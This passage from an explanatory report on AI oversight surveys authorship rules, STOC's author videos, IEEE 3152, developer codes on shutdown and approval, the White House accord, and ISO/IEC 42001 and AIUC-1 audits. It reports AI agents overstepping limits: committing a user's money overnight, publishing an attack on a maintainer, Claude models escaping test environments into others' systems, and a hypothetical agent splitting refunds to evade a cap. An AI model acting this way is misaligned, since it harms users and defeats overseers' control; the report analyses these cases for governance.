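Assigning the duties to the hospital does have one large advantage over the kernel's approach. The hospital chooses the software, decides how many images a doctor reads in an hour and pays for the training. If a doctor misses something because she had only forty seconds per image, a rule for hospitals at least applies to the people who set that limit.

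### Authorship and disclosure in journals

Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Its *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* sets four criteria that every listed author must meet, including approval of the final manuscript. Under the recommendations, authors should also be able to take public responsibility for the work and have confidence in the accuracy and integrity of their co-authors' contributions.

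AI can't meet the standard for authorship. Longwoods' *Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Technology*, a publisher's adaptation of the ICMJE text, explains that an AI tool can't be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality, as authorship requires. Humans are responsible for any material that AI helped to produce. Authors must disclose whether they used AI, and should describe how in both the cover letter and the paper. The ICMJE expanded its guidance in January 2026 with a new section on AI, which covers editors and reviewers as well as authors (The Publication Plan's *ICMJE Recommendations 2026 update* (2026)).

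Medical publishing therefore combines a duty to answer for the work with a duty to disclose AI use. The evidence so far suggests that the disclosure duty works about as badly as the kernel's tag did. Two research letters found that 3.3% to 5.7% of authors disclosed using AI in manuscripts they submitted to journals, and the summary in Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) calls these likely underestimates of actual use. Among the disclosures to JAMA Network journals, 68% were about correcting or refining language. Researchers may use AI mainly for that, or they may disclose the harmless uses and leave out the rest. We can't determine which from a count of disclosures.

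Computer science conferences have tried several approaches to AI use in papers within a couple of years. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, prohibited AI-generated text for its 2026 edition. For 2027 it permits such text if authors disclose substantive uses and remain fully responsible. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) explains the change. The organisers of the position paper track at NeurIPS (2026), a large machine learning conference, decided that authors' declarations were not enough because so many submissions appeared to break its policy. They began to audit the provenance of papers that show significant AI involvement. An audit takes more work than reading a declaration, but it is the only one of these measures that doesn't depend on authors disclosing their AI use honestly.

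### STOC asks authors to explain themselves

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is experimenting with new policies on AI. Its organisers were worried less about undisclosed AI use than about authors who don't understand their own papers. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier for authors to produce papers that solve important open problems without understanding those problems or the field. Such a paper can be correct, but its author may be unable to answer a basic question when presenting it at the conference.

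The 2027 edition therefore requires a 20- to 30-minute video with each submission, in which an author explains the results, the ideas behind the proofs and the main difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require at least one listed author to present the video and be visible in it. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but not to generate the presentation. A paper without a video by the deadline of 16 November 2026 counted as withdrawn.

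Other rules support the video. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, partly because authors should be willing to stand behind their work. Nobody may appear on more than five papers. Authors, committee members and reviewers may all use AI, and authors must disclose substantive use but not copy-editing. The organisers also suggest that every paper include a paragraph on "AI methodology", even if only to say that the authors used none. Readers can then notice when the paragraph is missing, whereas a missing kernel tag looks the same whether the author used no AI or didn't disclose it.

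Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. This gives the competence requirement force, but it could be unfair to a nervous speaker or someone presenting in a third language. The organisers don't expect polish, which helps a little.

A more basic problem with the method is that viewers can't interrupt a recording to ask questions. An author who has spent a weekend having a chatbot explain the proof to her could give a decent talk from notes and still fail at the first unexpected question, which was the organisers' original worry. She would still know far more about the proof than before, so even a coached video does some good. A ten-minute live call would test understanding better, but the committee's decision not to use one is understandable, given that the public list of submissions has 1,665 papers, against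 about 800 in each of the two preceding years. Even watching one 25-minute video per paper would take almost 700 hours.

The video also shows only whether the people who appear in it understand the paper. If just one of four authors appears, the other three may not understand the paper at all, though the call for papers makes all four responsible for its contents.

### IEEE 3152 and its marks

The rules above concern people within an occupation who can usually ask each other questions. A member of the public on the telephone often can't tell whether they're talking to a person. IEEE 3152, on "transparent human and machine agency identification", covers this situation.

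Watson (2025), in *IEEE 3152*, describes five categories:

- a real human being, unaltered
- an autonomous AI system
- a hybrid that operates under human oversight
- a human whose actions AI steers
- media that AI has significantly altered

The marks can be icons on a screen or robot, spoken notices on phone calls, or metadata that other software can read. They show who or what controls a communication, but not how an AI system reached its answer.

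The fourth category is useful because it covers people who only relay a system's output, such as a call-centre worker who reads out whatever the software puts on her screen. Most disclosure rules would treat the caller as having spoken to a person, but if the caller pleads for an exception, the software determines the answer. A mark for this category would let the caller know that.

The third is more worrying because letters that the broker's employee approved without reading could still carry the mark for a hybrid under human oversight. The client would then see an official-looking symbol for a check that never happened. A careful definition of "oversight" could prevent this, and Watson expects future versions to refine the definition of hybrid systems.

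Sources conflict on whether IEEE 3152 has been published. Watson, who chairs the working group, invites readers to buy "the published standard" from IEEE's store. IEEE's project page lists P3152 as a draft, with an active project authorisation that IEEE approved on 26 September 2024, and lists no active standards from the working group. The 2024 approval gave permission to do the work and did not approve a finished text. The current project may be revising an earlier text that is already in circulation, but IEEE would probably list that text. A company that displays the standard's marks should be able to name the version it follows.

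### Whether the human is fully responsible

The kernel, FAccT and the medical journals all have a version of the rule that the human remains fully responsible, whatever the AI did. The rule is easy to remember and stops people from blaming the software. But it is fair to blame someone for a bad result only if they could have known about the problem and had the ability and time to do something about it.

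In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. They could have looked the decisions up or left them out, and nobody forced them to keep defending the citations after others questioned them, so it would be strange to blame anyone else first.

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses this case alongside some harder ones. One man asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs. He couldn't pay, and ended up spending nearly 4,000 euros to attend. He hadn't asked for anything like the deal and couldn't have stopped it at the time. But before he went to bed, he could have withheld the agent's authority to commit his money.

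An earlier choice like that one is the usual basis for holding someone responsible when they had no chance to act. It also applies to the operator of a coding agent in another of Yao's cases. The agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The operator hadn't read the post, but had given the agent a blog and broad freedom to use it. This reasoning works much less well if an employer made the earlier choice. If the Davos agent had belonged to a company whose IT department gave it the power to sign contracts, the employee who typed the request would have had no decision to regret.

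Knowledge raises a similar difficulty. A user can't predict which steps an agent will take, and a developer can't predict which falsehood a model will produce, so neither foresees the particular harm. Some legal scholars reply that the general kind of harm is foreseeable even when the particular harm isn't. For example, anyone who lets an agent negotiate overnight knows that it might agree to something foolish. Yao accepts this as a reason to impose a duty of care, but argues that it doesn't settle how to divide the fault among several parties who could all have foreseen that kind of harm. That seems correct, since the user, the developer and the firm that set the agent up should all have been careful.

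Employers unknowingly break the premise that workers have enough time more often than any other. Suppose the translation company allows ten minutes for a leaflet that takes thirty to compare properly with the English. The post-editor has the right degree, the original text and full authority to change the word "once". If she misses it, she is held responsible under a rule of full human responsibility, even though the ten-minute limit would explain the error better.

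The main objection to the rule is that it moves blame to whoever handles the work last, often the person with the least say over how it is done. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has called this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A company can even profit from this arrangement, because the more responsibility the post-editor takes on by signing, the less the company needs to spend on better software or longer deadlines.

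One reply from the rule's defenders is that when responsibility is spread over many people, each may assume that another is checking, while a named person has a reason to check. This is true, but an incentive works only on someone who can respond to it. Threatening the post-editor won't give her thirty minutes instead of ten, although it might persuade her to refuse the job if she can afford to.

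A second reply is that full responsibility needn't be exclusive. Courts can hold several parties liable for one harm and divide the damages between them. The kernel's maintainers need one person to answer questions about a patch, and don't care how she and her employer share the blame afterwards. On this reading, the rule specifies who has to respond and leaves open who was at fault. This is a good reading, but it would be better if the rules spelled it out, because a disciplinary panel may take the words "full responsibility" literally.

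Defenders can also point out that many of the people under these rules choose to submit their work. Nobody has to send a kernel patch by a particular day or submit several papers to STOC, so an author who hasn't had time to check can wait. The recipient is usually the one short of time. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reports that one reviewer gave up those duties because of the time wasted on poor AI patches. In that setting, making the sender fully responsible puts the burden on the party with more time.

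The rule is therefore much fairer to a researcher or an independent programmer than to a doctor or a post-editor whose employer sets the pace of work. Most of the justification for the rule in a conference's policy no longer applies when an employer copies the same sentence into a staff handbook.

Yao instead proposes looking at the record of the interaction to find where the work departed from what the person had authorised. For the Davos deal, a court would ask whether the agent put the sponsorship to its user before agreeing. If it didn't, more of the responsibility should move to the developer, whom Yao would expect to build agents that confirm and log such steps. This works well when the agent did something that nobody approved. It helps less with the leaflet, where the log would show a qualified person opening the file, reading for ten minutes and pressing "accept". Assigning blame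 properly in that case would also require the company's work schedule.

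## What AI developers have committed to on human control

Yao would hold developers more responsible when an agent does something nobody approved. Developers have made some promises about human control, in separate documents from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic and in an accord that six companies signed with the White House. These documents contain many rules for AI models but few for the people who work with them.

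### Rules for models and rules for workflows

Rules for a model describe what the AI system should do, such as stopping when an authorised person tells it to, while rules for a workflow cover what people should do, such as reading the client's file before approving a refund of more than £200.

The developer can train a model to follow the first rule and test whether it does. The second rule depends on the insurance broker, which decides how many files its employee gets and how long she has for each.

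Either rule can fail while the other holds. The refund agent might obey every stop command but run at three in the morning, when nobody is there to give one. Or the employee might notice a bad run and press "stop", but the agent might finish the batch anyway.

### Shutdown in Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft published a 37-page draft of its Humanist AI Code of Conduct on 14 September 2026, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). The draft's overriding objective is that "humans must retain meaningful control over AI", as quoted in *Microsoft underscores human oversight in draft code of conduct on AI* (Tilo, 2026).

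Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026). THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) adds that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

That last rule could help the broker. Suppose a client is owed £900 and the software caps each refund at £200. An agent trying to pay the full amount could send five payments of £180, and the cap would allow each one. A model that followed Microsoft's rule would leave the refund unpaid and, ideally, tell the employee. The rule can therefore prevent actions that limits on tool calls may allow, but it doesn't determine which refunds need her approval.

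Hennis (2026) points out in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* that the code applies to Microsoft's own MAI models and not to the models it hosts for others. A broker that runs another company's model on Microsoft's cloud therefore gets no commitments under the code. Microsoft has not yet used the code in training, so no current model can breach it. The company held a six-week consultation and planned to publish a revised version toward the end of the year, to guide its models from 2027.

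Microsoft describes the code as the primary document behind its training, technical controls, monitoring and organisational culture. It says the code doesn't replace legal or governance processes, and that monitoring and incident response operate alongside it. Microsoft runs those checks itself. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called the code a constitution of sorts in an interview reported in Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). But Microsoft can both amend the code alone and judge its own compliance, which a government usually can't do with its country's constitution.

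The draft also rejects legal personhood for AI, so the model cannot be held responsible for a wrong refund. The broker and its supplier still have to settle which of them is responsible.

### Judgment in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI calls its Model Spec a "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). On 29 October 2026, it reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) makes faithfulness the foundation. Models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. They should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people value.

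OpenAI's reason for the change is that more capable models need judgment when instructions don't cover a situation, which is common at work. If the employee's request for a renewal letter doesn't say whether to offer a discount, a model with good judgment would ask before offering one. Judgment is harder to check than obedience to a fixed rule, though. A tester can find out in an afternoon whether a model always asks before offering a discount, but to check whether it asks whenever the employee would have wanted it to, the tester first has to know what she would have wanted.

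The October 2025 edition was more specific about shutdown and approval. It barred models from making shutdown evasion a goal of their own. It also called for models working autonomously to stay within a scope agreed with the user, which could include pauses for approval. Customers who rely on such wording should check it against the current edition.

The Spec binds only OpenAI's models. Separate usage policies set out how people should use ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming interface, according to the 2025 text reproduced in Naftiko's *OpenAI Model Spec*. OpenAI checks its models' compliance itself. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a set of difficult prompts, which OpenAI produced with AI models and expert reviewers, for testing how well models adhere to each principle. Such tests can measure how often a model ignores an instruction to stop. OpenAI can retrain a model that does this,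 but the Spec itself gives the broker no claim to compensation, so the broker would have to rely on its contract or the law.

### Approval in Anthropic's framework for agents

Anthropic comes closest to a rule for workflows in *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025). Its first principle is that people should keep control over how an agent pursues their goals, particularly before high-stakes decisions. In Anthropic's example, an agent finds that a company is overspending on software subscriptions, and the company would probably want a person to approve before it cancels any.

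The framework also describes how Anthropic applied the principle in Claude Code, its programming agent. By default, Claude Code could read files without asking but needed approval before it changed code or systems, and the user could stop or redirect it at any time. This default does more for oversight than a principle alone, because it prompts the user for approval even if her employer has never thought about requiring it.

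But users could also grant standing permission for routine tasks. Many people will do that after twenty requests in a day, and the agent will then act without waiting for them. Anthropic lets the customer decide who may grant such permission and for which tasks, and for the broker that decision matters more than the default.

The framework describes Anthropic's own approach and offers guidance to other developers. It includes no outside checker or penalty, so Anthropic could change the default without breaking any agreement.

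### What six companies promised the White House

President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general, and xAI is part of SpaceX.) The accord is two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

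- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that it doesn't hack or access systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

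Unlike the other three documents, the accord contains rules for people, but they apply to the developer's own staff, auditors and directors. None of the four layers requires anyone to approve an agent's actions or gives a user the power to interrupt or shut down a model. A company can decide for itself whether to include a shutdown procedure in its internal controls.

The September text had no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

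| Date | What each company has agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff that watches over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards that the controls have to meet |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for a first compliance review by an independent committee of directors |

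The companies made a weaker promise about the board meeting than about the other measures. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they "committed" to the minimum standards but only "will aim" to have the committee meet.

The order of the dates is also awkward, because an auditor hired on 31 December could spend a month without any minimum standards to audit against. The standards will be internal, so six companies could set six different minimums. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to establish common standards and best practices, which may narrow the differences later.

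The accord sets no deadline for an auditor to finish an audit. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls should monitor, and that the accord has no clear penalties for missing a date. A company could therefore meet every December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, naming a team and publishing a timetable.

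Trump called the deal "morally binding" when asked whether it was binding. The task force used sterner language in October, when it told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, so companies will probably take the warning seriously. But they can't tell from such a warning what the consequences of a breach would be. The accord also says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

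Microsoft has drafted some of the most explicit rules on shutdown, but it hasn't signed the accord, so the accord doesn't require it to hire an outside auditor.

### What is left to the customer

The accord doesn't cover oversight in the customer's workplace. Its controls continue during deployment, so they might detect that a model tends to break into other systems, but they won't detect that the broker's employee approves refunds without opening the files.

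Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) concludes that employers must answer for their own oversight, and notes that the accord doesn't change the laws that apply to them. Many employers aren't ready for this. In a 2026 survey by the law firm Littler Mendelson of more than 300 American executives, in-house lawyers and HR professionals, only 55% of employers had a formal process for reviewing or approving AI tools, and 45% had procedures for vetting outside AI vendors. The 55% figure covers approval of the tool itself, and the share that has decided which of the tool's actions need approval could well be lower.

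Human Resources Director suggests that employers ask who audits a vendor's models. The broker should also ask which actions the agent can take without approval, who can change that setting, and what happens to a half-finished task when someone stops the agent. A vendor can answer the last three questions without knowing how the underlying model was trained.

### Whether developers should write the rules

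Developers can act quickly. David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI czar, defended the accord as better than an international agreement that he doesn't expect to materialise. That comparison is slightly too favourable to the accord because it leaves out national laws and industry standards, though those can also be slow. ISO and IEC's guidance on human oversight is still a draft after more than three years, while the accord's signatories gave themselves about four months after signing to put minimum internal standards in place.

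Developers also have technical knowledge that outsiders lack. Before the accord, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents. Mascellino connects these disclosures with the accord's language on hacking. A standards committee would have had trouble writing that provision without these reports, because the incidents happened inside the companies' own tests. Another reason to involve developers in rules about models is that nobody else can train the models to follow them.

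This argument doesn't extend to workflows. OpenAI knows much more than the broker about why a model misreads a cancellation form, but the broker knows which clients cancel, what a wrong refund costs and how busy its staff are on Mondays.

The main objection is that a developer can rewrite its own rules. OpenAI acknowledges that the Model Spec has "evolved substantially" since the first version in 2024. Revision is often an improvement, and a rule written for the chatbots of 2024 may not suit agents that work through the night. But the broker may have dropped its own check because the developer's rules required the model to ask first. If the developer then removes that requirement, the broker has neither safeguard and may not notice for months.

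Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society Policy Institute welcomed the accord but made a related criticism, *Human Resources Director* reports. He said it lacks independence because the companies wrote the principles and hire the auditor. Auditors paid by the companies they audit are a general problem in certification, but companies writing the principles themselves is a problem specific to commitments like these. The accord has one advantage over a company's own code, which is that no single signatory can rewrite it. However, each signatory can still rewrite its minimum internal standards, which will contain most of the detail.

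A customer can partly protect itself by copying the rule it depends on into its contract, with the date of the edition. OpenAI made this easy by dedicating the 2025 Model Spec to the public domain. Getting a supplier to sign is harder. A large bank could probably insist on it, but a small broker will usually have to accept the supplier's standard terms and keep its own check in place.

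## How conformity is audited and certified

A small firm can't send its own inspectors to every supplier, so it usually relies on someone else's audit. How much it can trust that audit depends on what the auditor examined, who trained and supervised the auditor, and who paid for the work. ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 differ on almost all of these points.

### From application to certificate

Suppose the accounting firm that drafts reports with a chatbot wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It applies to a certification body, a company that audits organisations and issues certificates. Certification bodies must follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers management systems of every kind, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for AI. India's accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces most of both standards in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a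 checklist it uses to assess certification bodies.

In its application, the firm states the scope it wants, lists the processes it outsources and names any consultant who helped build its management system. The certification body can decline the application. If it accepts, it has to make sure the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. The firm could still leave out the chatbot in payroll, but if it includes the one in the tax department, it presumably can't leave out the step where reports go to clients. The firm also has to include the supplier's service in its risk assessment, even though the supplier is outside the scope.

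The audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the firm's documents, work out how it has designed its management system, and judge whether it is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they interview people, watch them work and read records to find out whether the system works and whether the firm follows its own policies and procedures. If the firm has committed in its Statement of Applicability to having a named reviewer for every report, an auditor can look for the names in a sample of reports and ask one of the reviewers what she checks.

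The auditors see only a sample, and they have to tell the firm that this leaves some uncertainty. The size of the sample matters a lot. If a share *p* of the reports went out without a review, and the auditor picks *n* reports at random, the chance that all of them look fine is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a firm skips the review for 4% of its reports and the auditor picks 25 reports at random, the chance that the auditor picks none of the unreviewed ones is about 36%. The auditor would almost certainly catch a firm that skips half its reviews, but could easily miss one that skips them only on its busiest days.

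When auditors find that the firm hasn't met a requirement, they record a nonconformity, which is major if it affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results. Before issuing a certificate, the certification body must verify that the firm has corrected any major nonconformity, but for a minor one it only has to accept the firm's plan to correct it. If the certification body can't verify the correction of a major nonconformity within six months of the end of stage 2, it has to repeat stage 2.

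Auditors may not suggest the cause of a nonconformity or how to fix it. An auditor who notices that reviewers have four minutes per report and skip the ledger check can record the skipped check, but can't advise the firm to give them ten minutes. This frustrates small firms, which might value the advice more than the certificate, but it stops auditors from returning a year later to judge their own recommendations. For a similar reason, someone who didn't take part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate.

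### Surveillance and renewal

An ISO 42001 certificate is valid for three years, with yearly checks in between, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. If the certification body grants it on 1 March 2027, the firm must have its first surveillance audit by 1 March 2028 and its second in 2029, and must complete its renewal audit before 1 March 2030.

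A surveillance audit needn't cover the whole system, but it must cover the firm's internal audits and management review, its handling of complaints, any changes, the remedies for earlier nonconformities, and the way the firm advertises its certificate. If the lead auditor's conclusion is positive, the certification body can leave the certificate in force without a separate decision. Review by a second person, required at the initial audit, is therefore optional in surveillance years unless the auditors find something serious.

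Between audits, the firm must report without delay any change that may affect its system's ability to meet the standard. NABCB's checklist gives examples, including new owners, new key managers, new sites and major changes to the management system. It does not list a new model behind the chatbot. That change could still count, but a firm that works through the examples might not think to report it, and a supplier may replace the model several times before the next renewal.

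Complaints from outsiders can also trigger a check. For example, a bank that lent money on the basis of a certified firm's incorrect report can complain to the certification body. The body must then consider whether the firm's management system is effective, and may audit the firm at short notice. The certification body must suspend the certificate if the firm persistently or seriously fails the requirements, or refuses scheduled audits. A suspension usually lasts no more than six months. If the firm hasn't resolved the problem by the deadline, the certification body withdraws the certificate or reduces its scope.

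At renewal, the auditors assess the system as a whole and review its performance over the three years. A firm that misses the renewal date has six months to finish the outstanding work. If it doesn't finish in that time, it must repeat at least stage 2.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 demands of auditors

ISO published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025, on the grounds that auditors need specialised knowledge to judge how an organisation manages AI (ISO, 2025). Under its rules, each auditor needs:

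- professional education or training equivalent to a university education
- four years' full-time work in information technology or data protection
- at least one year of work related to AI systems
- 24 hours of training that includes AI management audits
- recent auditing experience, either ten audit days or three complete audits of management systems

An audit team leader should normally have learned the role on at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but during a transition that can run into 2027, three information security audits are enough. This is hard to avoid with a new standard, because at first nobody has experience auditing against it, but a client in 2026 may get a lead auditor who knows far more about information security than about AI.

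One year of AI-related work also isn't much, and an auditor could have spent it on image recognition. It helps that the audit team as a whole must be competent for the client's particular scope. The team must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the responsible part of the management system. At the accounting firm, that could mean tracing a bad loan back to the four-minute deadline. This seems the most useful of the listed skills for judging oversight, and it is probably the hardest to teach in 24 hours.

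To stay independent, a certification body may not advise the clients it certifies on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name such as "assessment", and it may not outsource ISO/IEC 42001 audits to another company. Its staff may teach public courses if they give only generic information. It must also have insurance, or an equivalent, proportionate to its clients' turnover to cover breaches of its own duties during certification.

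None of this changes who hires the auditors. The accounting firm picks the certification body, pays its fees and can go elsewhere next time.

### Who checks the certification bodies

Certification bodies can apply to be assessed by a national accreditation body. ISO/IEC 42006 allows accreditation bodies to use it as their criteria (ISO, 2025), and several have adopted it. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems* lists it among the American accreditor's requirements. In Britain, UKAS has finished a pilot and is taking applications. The Standards Council of Canada accredited its first certification body against a draft of ISO/IEC 42006 and then began moving that body to the final text (IAF, 2025).

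ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, according to the audit firm Sensiba. The final text of ISO/IEC 42006 appeared ten months later, so the earliest accredited certificates were issued by companies that had not yet been assessed against it. Three-year certificates from that period will expire by the summer of 2028.

The IAF, the international body that used to coordinate accreditation, ceased operations on 1 January 2026 and refers visitors to Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated. Older guides that tell buyers to look for the IAF's name are out of date on this point.

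Accreditation is usually voluntary, so companies can sell AI audits without it. A3's *BSI first to gain UKAS and RvA accreditation to certify ISO/IEC 42001* mentions worries about a "wild west" of unchecked providers. The item is about BSI, which competes with those providers, but the worry is reasonable because customers can't easily tell whether an unaccredited auditor is good.

### What the certificate attests

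An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests, on the basis of a sample, that an organisation's management system met the standard within a stated scope. The certificate must identify the version of the Statement of Applicability that the auditors relied on and state that it doesn't authorise anyone to label products, processes or services. An accounting firm that holds a certificate may announce it on its website, but may not put a certification mark on the cover of a client's report, because readers could think the report itself was certified.

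Auditors assess whether the management system can ensure that the firm meets its legal duties, not whether the firm has met them. The rules include a note that the audit is not a check of legal compliance.

Outsiders learn little about how well an organisation did in its audit. Anyone can ask the certification body whether a certificate is still valid and what it covers, although in exceptional cases the organisation can have some of this withheld. The audit findings are confidential unless the organisation publishes them. An organisation with eleven minor nonconformities gets the same certificate as one with none, provided its plan for correcting each has been accepted. A customer with some bargaining power could ask to see the audit report in addition to the certificate.

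According to IAF, one lesson of the Canadian pilot is that ISO/IEC 42001 is "intentionally general", so organisations in higher-risk settings should pair it with sector-specific schemes that add testable criteria and sampling rules, as forestry and food safety already do. A scheme for accountants might require the auditor to repeat the ledger check on a sample of sixty reports. The chance of missing the firm that skips 4% of its reviews would then fall from 36% to about 9%. Repeating the checks would also reveal reviews that were done badly, which a search for reviewers' names can't do.

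### Self-assessment and guidance

The Cloud Security Alliance offers a cheaper starting point in its STAR for AI programme, which builds on its AI Controls Matrix. At the first level, a company assesses itself and publishes its answers. A higher level involves a third-party audit. Published answers have some value even if nobody has verified them, because a customer can read them, ask for the documents behind them and complain if they are false. But they are still the company's own claims, so a buyer who sees "STAR for AI" in a brochure should ask which level it refers to.

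Several other documents in this field give only guidance, so there is nothing in them for a certification body to certify:

- NIST's AI Risk Management Framework
- NIST's draft profile on cybersecurity and AI
- ISO/IEC 42105, the draft guidance on human oversight
- Australia's *Guidance for AI Adoption*
- the Financial Stability Board's draft sound practices

A consultant can still review a company against any of these guidance documents and write a favourable letter. The letter may be sound, but the consultant set the criteria, because the guidance doesn't define a pass. Guidance can become certifiable if someone turns it into requirements, as happened with the Joint Commission's guidance for hospitals.

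### How AIUC-1 certification works

An AIUC-1 certificate covers a particular agent system, such as the one that pays refunds for the insurance broker. The company that sells the agent would normally apply for it. *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC authorised, describes the process.

The vendor first decides which agents to put forward. Schellman says vendors typically start with the riskiest. AIUC then compares the vendor's policies, documents and safeguards with the standard, and works with the vendor to fill the gaps. Next, AIUC attacks the agent with test scenarios to see whether it leaks data, invents facts, makes unsafe tool calls or obeys malicious instructions hidden in its input. Finally, an outside firm audits the evidence. Most organisations finish within four to eight weeks.

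The certificate lasts 12 months, and the vendor has to pass technical tests at least every three months to keep it valid, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) adds that AIUC doesn't publicly document what happens if an agent fails one of these tests, including whether the vendor gets time to fix the problem. Mindgard sells testing tools, so it has an interest in worrying vendors, but a customer would also want to know whether the refund agent would lose its certificate as soon as it failed a test in April or could go on paying refunds until July.

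At least seven firms offer the audits. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation while it completes an audit under observation, lists Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as fellow auditors. BSI also audits operational controls for the scheme, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Another firm, LRQA, has been looking for pilot clients.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
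|---|---|---|
| Subject of the certificate | An organisation's management of AI | A particular agent system |
| Author of the standard | ISO and IEC committees | AIUC |
| Who reviews the evidence | The certification body | An outside audit firm |
| Who attacks the agent in tests | Nobody, unless the organisation arranges it | AIUC |
| Who issues the certificate | The certification body | AIUC |
| Who accredits the auditors | A national accreditation body | AIUC |
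| Who may help to close gaps | Anyone except the certification body | AIUC, among others |
| Validity | Three years | 12 months |
| Checks in between | Surveillance audit every year | Technical tests at least every three months |

AIUC-1's best feature is its technical tests. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could approve the broker's procedures without seeing the agent handle a refund, whereas AIUC tries to make the agent pay a refund it shouldn't.

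Mindgard puts the library at more than 5,000 scenarios, but many are variants of the same attack, and the number that involve a given agent's tools matters more than the total. Suppose 100 of them involve refunds, and the agent pays a refund that isn't owed in 1% of such cases. By the formula above, it would still get through all 100 without a mistake about 37% of the time. It could then be certified and still make about two such mistakes a day if it handled 200 such requests daily.

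Three months is also a long time for a system that its vendor can change in an afternoon. AIUC's own list of changes that should trigger a reassessment includes a new model, rewritten instructions and different safety settings. A customer could ask for the dates of the last test and the last change. If the change came later, the test result applies to an earlier version of the agent.

### Zeltser's objections to AIUC-1

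Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who has written about compliance certificates for years, considers an AIUC-1 report useful evidence that somebody tested the agent. But in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, he also raises three problems with the scheme's structure.

**Vague scope.** Zeltser's first premise is that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". If so, the vendor decides what counts as an agent, which agent to certify, and which tools, data flows and settings to include. A vendor could then certify a cautious version of its agent and sell the broker a version with more powers. The certificate would be accurate for the cautious version but wouldn't cover the one the broker uses.

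AIUC has since proposed a definition in its submission to the Financial Stability Board, though that document doesn't present it as an amendment to AIUC's own standard. The definition distinguishes an agent from an "agentic system", which includes the models, instructions, memory, tools, permissions, other agents and human approval points around it. AIUC also argues that assessing the underlying model alone can't establish whether a particular deployment is under control. This answers much of Zeltser's worry in principle, but in practice disclosure matters more than a definition. If the certificate or its report lists the exact configuration, the broker can compare it with what it bought, however "agent" is defined. Zeltser accordingly advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered.

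Vendors pick their own auditors, and audit firms compete for repeat business. Zeltser adds that promises of a "fast and easy" process have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports, an older type of assurance report on service companies. He concludes that the same pressure could affect how closely an AIUC-1 auditor examines the evidence.

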